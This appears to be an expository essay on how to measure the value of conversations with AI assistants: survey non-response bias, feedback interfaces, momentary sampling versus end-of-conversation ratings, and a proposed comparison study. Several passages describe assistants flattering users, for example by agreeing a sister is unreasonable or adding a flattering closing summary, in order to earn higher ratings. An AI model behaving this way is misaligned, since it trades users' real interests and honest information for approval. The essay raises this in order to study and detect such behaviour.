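The rate is even lower on Meta AI, where users can add a heart to a message by pressing and holding it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of messages receive one. The hearts cluster in conversations about emotional bonding, recommendations and personal writing. Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts, using messages without one as negative examples, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

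The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them in a live test, which is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages from a starting rate of 0.1%. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell in offline tests. Han and colleagues also warn that too much of this training can produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A programmer who never sends hearts can affect this reward only by lowering the score it gives to good code.

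Emailed surveys can get higher response rates, especially within a company. *AI Where It Matters* (2025) describes one sent to 8,000 Microsoft developers, with a raffle and one reminder. It drew 1,193 responses (14.9%), and 860 remained after the researchers removed incomplete and careless answers and those from people with no experience of AI. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey emailed to 28,130 people, with a response rate of 9%. 1,806 people (6.4%) finished it.

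A survey about a personal subject had a lower response rate. For *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026), Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues emailed people who had signed up six months earlier for Ash, a mental-health assistant. Of 5,879 regular users, 4.5% completed the survey. Of 15,270 people who had used Ash at most once, 0.7% did, although reminders offered them $10 each.

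Among respondents with a chronic illness, 61% of regular users said their mental health had improved, compared with 34% of the others. Non-response alone could explain this gap. The survey would have produced these results with a true figure of 48% in both groups if improvement made regular users about 1.75 times as likely to answer and the others less likely to answer by the same factor. Too few people replied to rule this out.

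People who have agreed to take part in a study answer much more often. Wrzus and Neubauer (2022), in *Ecological momentary assessment*, pooled 477 articles on momentary sampling, covering 677,536 participants. Average compliance (the share of prompts that people answer) was 79%, though m-Path's *Predictors of response compliance in ESM / EMA research* cautions that compliance varies hugely between studies and between people. The typical study sent six prompts a day for a week, and payment increased compliance, according to a summary in *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*.

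Wrzus and Neubauer found no link between the number of prompts and compliance, but *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2022), an analysis of 488 studies, found lower compliance when studies had more prompts and more days. Compliance also fell over time in *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study* (Howard and Lamb, 2023), from 88.9% to 70% among 196 students. Surprise bonuses made no difference, and students answered fewer surveys in the week after winning a gift card.

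Compliance rates also leave out people who declined to join. *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology* cites a meta-analysis in which only 53% of the people recruited enrolled. If 53% join and answer 79% of prompts, researchers receive reports on about 42% of the moments they wanted to sample. Most users of an assistant haven't agreed to join a study, so a developer shouldn't expect 79% of them to answer a question during a chat.

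### How 60% satisfied becomes 79%

Suppose an assistant has 10,000 users, and satisfied users are more likely to answer a survey.

| | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6,000 | 4,000 | 60% |
| Response rate | 5% | 2% | |
| Answers | 300 | 80 | 79% |

The usual margin of error for 380 answers is about ±4 points, so the survey appears to rule out the true figure. With ten times as many users, the margin would shrink to about ±1.3 points, still around 79%. The size of the bias depends on how the two response rates compare:

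observed odds = true odds × (response rate of the satisfied ÷ response rate of the dissatisfied).

Here the true odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the ratio of response rates is 2.5. The observed odds are therefore 3.75, which corresponds to 79%.

A developer who sees only the answers doesn't know that ratio. The true share of satisfied users could be anywhere from 3% (300 ÷ 10,000), if all 9,620 silent users were dissatisfied, to 99.2% (9,920 ÷ 10,000), if they were all satisfied. These limits assume nothing about the silent users, and the gap between them always equals the share who didn't answer.

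Narrower limits require an assumption about who answers. For example, if satisfied users are at least as likely to answer as dissatisfied ones, but no more than three times as likely, the true share of satisfied users is between 56% and 79%.

Comparing two versions of an assistant removes the bias only if both have the same pattern of non-response. Suppose a new version satisfies 65% of users, but only 4% of satisfied users answer the survey, down from 5%, perhaps because the assistant no longer ends with a cheerful request for feedback. The survey again shows 79%, and the developer misses the five-point improvement.

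### Who reviews hotels and holiday homes

Online reviews provide some of the best evidence on who volunteers an opinion. *The polarity of online reviews* (Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl, 2020) examined more than 280 million reviews from 25 platforms. Most were very positive, some were negative and few were in between. The strength of this pattern depended on how selective customers were about what they reviewed. But reviews alone can't show whether people with moderate opinions stay silent or are rare.

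Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, used private survey scores from a hotel group's guests to test who writes public reviews without being asked. Of the survey takers whom the hotel had not asked for a public review, 5% gave a private score of 4 or less out of 10. Of those in this group who wrote one anyway, 10% had given such a score, so very dissatisfied guests were over-represented among the reviewers.

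The hotel group also asked a random quarter of survey takers to post a review. The request most encouraged guests with moderate scores to post, so the spread of ratings became more representative. The average was no more accurate, because requested and unrequested reviews overstated guests' private ratings equally. The private ratings may also be biased, since only about 2% of invited guests answered the survey.

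Delaying a survey could make moderate opinions rarer among the responses. *What Drives Extremity Bias in Online Reviews?* (Brandes, Godes and Mayzlin, 2019) considers whether people with moderate experiences lose interest in reviewing sooner than people with extreme ones. If that also happens with assistants, a survey sent three weeks after a conversation will mostly get answers from people who still feel strongly about it. Some other problems with online reviews, such as the fake reviews Sterner (2026) discusses in *Biases in online reputation systems*, should matter less for private ratings of an assistant.

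### What the remedies assume

The weighting that corrects for uneven prompting can also correct for groups that rarely reply. Suppose half of an assistant's 10,000 users use it often, and 80% of them are satisfied and 6% answer the survey. Of the occasional users, 40% are satisfied and 1% answer. The survey gets 300 answers from frequent users and 50 from occasional ones, and 74% of respondents are satisfied. Weighting the two groups equally gives the correct figure of 60%.

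As before, weighting fails if satisfaction affects who answers within a group. Stone and colleagues warn that no statistical method can fully protect against answers missing for such reasons. Weighting also reduces precision. In this example, the 350 weighted answers are about as informative as 171 equally weighted ones.

Weighting also can't make up for missing answers from people who never had a chance to respond. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of ChatGPT's voice feature through a pop-up on the website, although the feature was at first available only on phones. Anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone couldn't see the survey.

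Reminders reduce bias only if they increase the share of responses that come from underrepresented users. If a reminder doubled both response rates in the first example, to 10% and 4%, the survey result would still be 79%. The developer can compare early and late answers, but using late answers to represent users who never respond assumes that late responders and non-responders are alike.

Payment can attract people who have no strong feelings. In *More Reviews May Not Help*, Fradkin and Holtz (2021) analysed an Airbnb experiment on guests who had not reviewed their stay after about eight days, at homes with no earlier reviews. All the guests received a reminder, which also offered a $25 coupon for a random half of the homes. The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. The extra reviews therefore averaged about 4.28 stars, assuming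 that the coupon neither changed the ratings of guests who would have reviewed anyway nor discouraged anyone from reviewing.

Even with the coupon, guests who had complained to customer service were less likely to leave a review. A coupon for another stay is also worth least to someone who never wants to use Airbnb again. Free credits for an assistant would have the same weakness, so cash would be fairer.

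Randomised incentives like this one also help to estimate how people who don't respond would rate. The average rating fell from 4.48 among guests who needed only a reminder to 4.28 among those who also needed a coupon. If ratings kept falling at the same rate as guests became more reluctant to respond, the average over all guests would be about 4.07. But 63% of guests didn't respond even with the coupon, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. A developer could test it over a wider range by randomly assigning several amounts, such as $0, $5 and $20.

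The most reliable remedy is to follow up intensively with a small random sample of the people who didn't respond. In the first example, the developer could pick 200 of the 9,620 silent users and offer them generous payment, several reminders and a choice of phone or email. About 59% of the silent users are satisfied, so if all 200 answered, combining their answers with the original 380 would give an estimate close to 60%, with a margin of error of about ±7 points. If only 160 answered, the lowest and highest possible satisfaction rates, assuming nothing about the rest, would be 19 points apart instead of 96, before allowing for chance.

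An 80% response rate is hard to get from people who never agreed to take part. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) describes an automated interviewer that tried to reach 104 adults over three days. Seventy picked up, 29 of them hung up during the introduction, and 30 finished the survey. Recruiting people in advance and paying them makes a high response rate easier to get, as the UK AI Security Institute did in the trial that kept about 95% of its participants, but then the results may not apply to people who wouldn't join.

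### How many answers a comparison needs

Suppose 30% of users regret acting on an assistant's advice, and a developer wants to know whether a new version reduces this to 28%. For percentages, the 16/*d*² rule for the number of answers in each group becomes

*n* = 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²,

where *p* is the starting rate and *d* is now the difference between the two rates. This gives 16 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 0.02² = 8,400 answers per group. At a 10% response rate, the developer has to invite 84,000 users of each version. At the 4.5% that regular Ash users managed, it would take about 187,000. Paying $10 for each of the 16,800 answers would cost $168,000, and a five-minute survey would take up 1,400 hours of users' time.

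A large developer could afford this, but non-response could still produce a false result. Suppose the new version doesn't reduce regret, but 9% of users who regret its advice respond instead of 10%. Measured regret would fall from 30% to about 28%, which is the whole improvement the developer was looking for. The overall response rate would fall only from 10% to 9.7%, which is easy to overlook. It may therefore be better to spend part of the budget on following up with non-respondents than to spend it all on more invitations.

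A survey needs far fewer answers to detect a bigger effect. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% takes about 1,340 answers per group. A developer could reserve follow-up surveys for major changes to the assistant, or survey only users whose conversations led to a decision.

### Why users give poor feedback

Some users don't give useful feedback because it takes too much effort. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes four barriers, based on interviews with 16 people about conversations with AI that went wrong. When an assistant lost track of the goal, people often started a new chat instead of correcting it. When its claims were hard to verify, they accepted answers they hadn't checked. Some knew an answer was wrong but couldn't explain why, and the assistant rarely asked. Many gave too little information, repeating the request or asking the assistant to "improve the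 flow". Most of the five less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, an interface similar to ChatGPT's. Users could highlight a passage and comment on it, compare two versions of a text, or open a panel where the model generated questions to clarify their feedback. Twenty people spent at least 20 minutes on a writing task with each interface.

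| | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback that referred to the goal | 32% | 58% |
| Feedback that said what to change | 66% | 91% |
| Clearly worded feedback | 78% | 85% |
| Average length, in characters | 242 | 585 |
| Perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Satisfaction with the text (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.91 |

The gains in the first two rows and in length are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in clarity could be. Some of the extra length may be quoted text, because the software added highlighted passages to the user's message. People found it easier to give feedback with FeedbackGPT, but did not feel significantly more productive or prefer the resulting text. Nine of the 20 still felt that the burden of giving the right feedback was on them.

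A comment attached to a sentence is more useful to a developer than a thumbs-down because it shows where the answer went wrong. But everyone in this study had agreed to spend an hour on it. The results show that a better interface can improve feedback from willing people, but not whether more people would give feedback.

### Why behaviour over-represents heavy users

Implicit signals, such as clicks, avoid ordinary non-response because users don't have to answer a question. In the Asta study, users clicked a link in at least 15% of one tool's reports, a far larger share than received a thumbs rating. But heavy users generate most of the records. Suppose 100 heavy users have 50 conversations a week each, and 900 light users have one each. If 90% of the heavy users' conversations go well but only 50% of the light users' do, 84% of all conversations go well. Giving each user equal weight instead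 yields 54%.

The developer can correct this by calculating a score for each user before averaging. That doesn't help with people who stop using the assistant, because they leave no further behaviour to record. Researchers may also exclude light users deliberately. *Reading Between the Lines* covered only people who had made more than 10 requests, a threshold based on median use, to avoid counting people who were just trying the assistant out. Many of the people it excluded may have left because they didn't like the assistant.

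Some signals also require the user to do something further. In the same study, a third of conversations contained only one user message, so they had no later message that could show satisfaction or frustration. The researchers detected such feelings in about 8% of turns, and roughly seven in eight of those feelings were negative. Like ratings, this signal depends on which users choose to express a feeling.

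Surveys can have the same bias towards heavy users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 81.4% of the people who finished a long survey about AI assistants reported using them daily, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. Satisfaction with ChatGPT didn't differ significantly between the two groups (3.83 versus 3.50 out of 5), but the 3.50 comes from only 20 people. A one-question survey would lose fewer light users.

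### Asking about a private conversation

People who signed up for Ash agreed at the start to share data for research, but the survey came six months later, when many had probably forgotten agreeing. For a sensitive subject, it is better to ask at the end of the conversation, "May we ask you in two weeks how this went?" Users don't know the outcome yet, so it can't affect whether they agree. It can still affect whether they answer later, so the developer should record refusals separately from missing answers.

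The survey can expose or upset someone. An email with the subject "How did things go with your sister?" could appear on a screen that the sister can see. The question may also be painful if a quarrel with her ended badly, and if users in that position don't answer, the advice will look better than it was. A neutral subject line and a login before any details appear would protect the user's privacy but wouldn't remove this bias.

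Developers can also limit what they collect. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. They stored only the labels and linked some of them to survey answers through an internal user identifier. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* tracked no user information beyond feedback and examined the papers only as each analysis required.

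Anonymous surveys protect privacy better, but the developer can't weight the answers without knowing something about who gave them. One compromise is to store each answer with a few broad facts, such as the version of the assistant, the kind of task and how often the person uses it, then delete the link to the account. The developer should merge rare combinations of these facts, since people in a group of one or two could still be identifiable.

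## Which measure comes closest to the experienced value of a conversation?

Momentary sampling comes closest to experienced value. An end-of-conversation rating is a rougher approximation but easier to collect, and the other measures mostly track something else, so the measures would disagree even if every user answered every question. This ranking matters only if experienced value is the right standard, and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who did most to promote that standard, came to doubt it.

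### The case for judging by moments

In *Objective happiness*, Kahneman (1999) argued that people use mental shortcuts to answer questions about their general happiness, and that each shortcut has its own biases. He therefore wanted governments to aim to improve people's moment-to-moment experience rather than their reported satisfaction.

Kahneman and Riis, in *Living, and thinking about it*, explain why in-the-moment reports deserve more trust than later ones. To say how you feel now, you only have to notice the feeling. To judge a past episode, you have to recall many feelings and combine them sensibly, and either step can go wrong. In their example, a music lover enjoys a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. The noise ruined only the memory, because the half-hour of pleasure had already happened, although people would say that it ruined the experience.

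The example applies to some conversations better than others. If an assistant crashes after a pleasant hour of talk about novels, the user still enjoyed that hour. But if the crash destroys a report they were writing together, the user loses most of what the hour was for.

Experience and evaluation can also depend on different things. Kahneman and Riis describe a day reconstruction study of 1,018 working women in Texas. The women's evaluations of their lives correlated at 0.38 with their feelings on a single day. Income correlated at 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with enjoyment during the day. Divorced women were slightly less satisfied with their lives than married women, but reported slightly better moods. One day is a small sample of a person's life, so the true correlation between feelings and life satisfaction is probably higher than 0.38.

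### What a moment can miss

Alexandrova (2005), in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'*, objects that people sometimes learn only later something they need to know to judge their own lives. Someone might be thrilled by a rival's failure, then feel ashamed and decide the thrill was not happiness. A woman might be content for years with a partner who is secretly using her. A mountaineer might look back on a gruelling climb as the best time of their life. Alexandrova argues that people should be free to revise their judgements in such cases, because the usual reason for asking people about their own well-being is that they are the best judges of it.

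Alexandrova accepts that nothing in these examples changes what the person felt at the time. They are good evidence that feelings are not all that matters, but they don't show that momentary reports measure feelings badly. The mountaineer is a weaker example than the others, because the climb may have felt worthwhile even when it hurt. Kahneman and Riis point out that people can report engagement, purpose and boredom as they happen. A developer could therefore ask "Does this feel worthwhile?" as well as "How do you feel?"

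The deceived woman is a harder case because no question about her feelings would have revealed the deception. Asking a user about their feelings also would not reveal that an assistant had just confidently told them something false.

Kahneman's view shifted in stages. With Riis, he dropped his earlier position that people's evaluations are just flawed measures of their happiness. He and Riis recommended measuring experience and evaluation separately, because memories guide decisions and people care deeply about the story of their lives. They offered no general rule for cases where the two measures conflict. In a 2018 interview, *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (Conversations with Tyler), Kahneman said he had left happiness research partly because people seem to want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives rather than to have the best possible experience. Mitrouchev (2023),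 in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, quotes a similar remark and suggests that a theory of welfare might be better built on remembered utility, or might have to return to people's choices.

But what people want doesn't determine what is good for them. If remembered value were the only standard, an assistant could make a wasted hour count as better by ending it with a flattering summary.

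Alexandrova argues that the right standard depends on the situation. Pain may be nearly all that matters when comparing ways to perform a colonoscopy, while fairness matters more in a court. Support for disabled people should be judged by their feelings, dignity and autonomy. By the same reasoning, a chat for company and a question about a suspicious mole should be judged by different standards.

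### Memory and the wish to repeat

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, tested whether the wish to repeat a holiday depends on how people felt during it or on how they remember feeling. Handheld computers prompted 41 students to report their feelings at seven random moments a day during holidays that lasted eight days on average. The students also predicted their feelings beforehand and recalled them a few days after the holiday and again after four weeks. About a week later, they rated from 1 to 7 whether they would take the same holiday again, knowing what they now knew.

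The students predicted and remembered both more enjoyment (by more than 0.6 standard deviations) and more unpleasant feelings (by more than 0.5) than they reported at the time. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people overlook the uneventful hours between the highlights and the mishaps.

Students who had enjoyed the holiday more at the time were keener to repeat it. But when the researchers analysed predictions, momentary reports and memories together, only memories predicted the wish to go again. This was true for overall enjoyment, pleasant feelings and unpleasant feelings. Random error in the momentary reports probably doesn't explain this, because each student's average came from dozens of reports.

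With only 41 students, the study could easily have missed a modest direct effect of experience. The students also only said whether they wanted to repeat the experience, and didn't have to book anything. That wish is itself a judgement made from memory, so it is not very surprising that it agrees with another judgement made from memory. Experience still mattered indirectly, because students who had enjoyed themselves more also remembered more enjoyment.

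If conversations work the same way, end-of-conversation ratings may predict return visits better than momentary reports do. That wouldn't show that the ratings reflect the experience more closely.

### Two conversations that the measures rank differently

Suppose two users have each quarrelled with a sister. One assistant points out that the user broke a promise, and suggests an apology. The conversation is uncomfortable, but the user apologises a few days later and the sisters make up. The other assistant agrees that the sister is unreasonable and drafts a sharp message. The user enjoys the conversation and sends the message, and the sister stops replying. The measures might give these results, which are invented:

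| Measure | What it can track | Painful but useful | Pleasant but harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentary sampling (0 to 10) | Experienced value | 3.5 | 7.5 |
| End-of-conversation rating (1 to 5) | Remembered value, minutes later | 3 | 5 |
| Implicit signals | Choice | Leaves without copying anything | Sends the draft unchanged |
| Hindsight simulation (1 to 5) | Predicted downstream value | 4 | 2 |
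| Follow-up survey (1 to 5) | Remembered value, and downstream value as the user sees it | 5 | 2 |
| Task-outcome check | Downstream value | Sisters speaking | Sisters not speaking |

The first three measures favour the harmful conversation and the last three favour the useful one. The momentary reports are accurate, because the harmful conversation was more pleasant to have. But it would be a mistake to train an advice-giving assistant on those reports alone.

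If the second user decides that her sister was impossible to get along with anyway, the follow-up score could also be a 5. The outcome check would still record that the sisters aren't speaking, but it can't show whether that is a loss, because not speaking to an abusive sister might be the best result available.

Some harm builds up too slowly for any measure of a single conversation to detect. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but weeks of them can delay the user from looking at the situation honestly. A developer would have to follow the user across conversations to notice this.

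Alexandrova suggests combining experience with hindsight by going through the record of someone's momentary reports with them and letting them revise it. A few weeks after a conversation, a developer could show willing users the transcript with their original ratings and ask which ratings they would now change. The developer should keep both versions, since the originals are the better record of how the conversation felt and the revisions show what the user now thinks of it.

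### Measures taken on the same conversations

The health-coach study by Ozolcer and Bae allows one direct comparison between users' star ratings and an outcome check on the same answers. A web search passed the check if the answer included a working link and the evidence matched the claim. Code passed if it ran and produced a properly labelled chart or table. Answers that passed averaged 4.08 stars, and those that failed averaged 3.58.

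About 81% of tool uses succeeded. Given the spread of the ratings, this implies a correlation of roughly 0.2 between tool success and star rating. Response time was about as strongly related to ratings (a correlation of −0.18), and slower responses tended to get lower ratings. One of the seven answers that used the email tool failed the check but still got five stars. All these figures are rough because there were only seven users.

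The study also estimated what would happen if the coach used a tool for every answer instead of never using one. For two of the four types of user, the score based largely on tool outcomes rose while estimated satisfaction fell. Part of that rise comes from the scoring, because the tool outcome counted as +1 when a tool succeeded and 0 when no tool was used, however good the answer was.

Two larger trials compared other pairs of measures. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, immediate ratings tracked the value of people's purchases only when the assistant was honest. In the British advice trial, people's intentions at the end of the conversation predicted whether they later reported following the advice.

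None of these three studies recorded how people felt during a conversation, so none shows how close an end-of-conversation rating comes to experienced value. The nearest evidence is from research on medical procedures and daily moods, where the correlation between people's later reports and the average of their momentary reports was often between 0.55 and 0.75. Developers can't get the missing evidence from their ordinary records either because, as Anderson and colleagues note, platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed what the user did or helped with the problem.

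### A study that would compare them

Kahneman and Riis's planned comparison of French and American happiness is a good model because they stated in advance which results would support which conclusion. They expected the French to report less satisfaction with life but similar feelings from moment to moment. They also proposed checking people's reports against brain activity, in case the French describe the same feelings in more negative terms.

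A developer could test the measures of a conversation in a similar spirit. It would recruit 4,800 people who each have a real problem with a result that someone can check within three weeks, such as a purchase, an exam or a repair that a landlord keeps putting off. It would randomly assign 1,200 of them to each of four versions of an assistant:

- a plain version;
- the same version with a cheerful closing summary;
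- a flattering version;
- a candid version that points out the user's mistakes.

Two versions would not be enough, because a useless measure would rank them correctly half the time. The flattering version should be no worse than assistants already on the market. The developer should keep it away from high-stakes problems and tell participants about it afterwards.

In each group, 1,000 people would be asked twice, at random moments, how they feel on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 marked as neutral. The other 200 would not be asked. Comparing the end-of-conversation ratings of people who were and weren't asked would reveal any effect of the questions larger than about 0.11 standard deviations.

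When the conversation ends, half the participants would rate it overall and half would estimate how they had felt on average during it. The software would log edits and return visits. Three weeks later, participants would be paid to answer a survey question adapted from the spring-break study: knowing what they now know, would they have the same conversation again? Someone who doesn't know which version each person used would check the task results.

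Two prompts give only a rough picture of a conversation, and the analysis has to allow for that. If answers to the two prompts have a correlation of *r*, the reliability of their average (the share of its variation that reflects real differences between conversations) is

2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*).

With *r* = 1/3, the reliability is 0.5. An end-of-conversation rating whose true correlation with average experience is 0.8 would then show a correlation of only 0.8 × √0.5 = 0.57. Dividing by √0.5 recovers the true figure. Without this correction, an analysis like Wirtz and colleagues' could attribute to memory an effect that is due to experience, just because a measure based on two prompts is noisier than one based on dozens.

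Comparisons between versions don't need the correction, because the noise averages out over many people, but they do need more participants. By the 16/*d*² rule, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per version. With a reliability of 0.5, it takes about 800, which is how many of the 1,000 would remain if 80% answered their prompts.

Suppose the study produced these invented averages:

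| Version | Momentary reports (0 to 10) | End-of-conversation rating (1 to 5) | Follow-up (1 to 5) | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 70% |
| Cheerful ending | 6.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 70% |
| Flattering | 6.6 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 58% |
| Candid | 5.5 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 78% |

Here the end-of-conversation ratings and the momentary reports both rank the flattering version first and the candid one last. But the ratings place the version with the cheerful ending 0.3 points above the plain version, although the two felt equally good on average. The rating would therefore be a fair substitute for momentary sampling when the versions end similarly. If the gap disappeared among people asked to estimate their average feelings, the developer should switch to that question. If neither wording matched the momentary ranking, momentary sampling would be worth the extra effort whenever versions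 are judged by how they feel to users.

If the follow-up scores agreed with the outcome checks for purchases and exams, the developer would have some reason to trust follow-ups about quarrels, where no good check exists. But if the flattering version scored highest in the follow-up and still solved the fewest problems, that would mean many users had never learned what went wrong, and the developer would have to rely on outcome checks wherever it could.

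Implicit signals and hindsight simulation would be useful if they ranked the versions in the same order as a measure that takes more effort to collect. For example, if people kept more of the candid version's text than of the flattering version's, edits might be an easier substitute for outcome checks. If people returned most often to the flattering version, return visits would be a poor guide to whether problems were solved.

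The study couldn't show how much the experience of a conversation should count against its results. In the table, the candid version solves eight more problems per hundred than the plain one, but its conversations are half a point less pleasant. Alexandrova thinks the people being studied should have a say in such choices. The developer could show participants both figures and ask which version they would want for an exam, for a quarrel and for a lonely evening.
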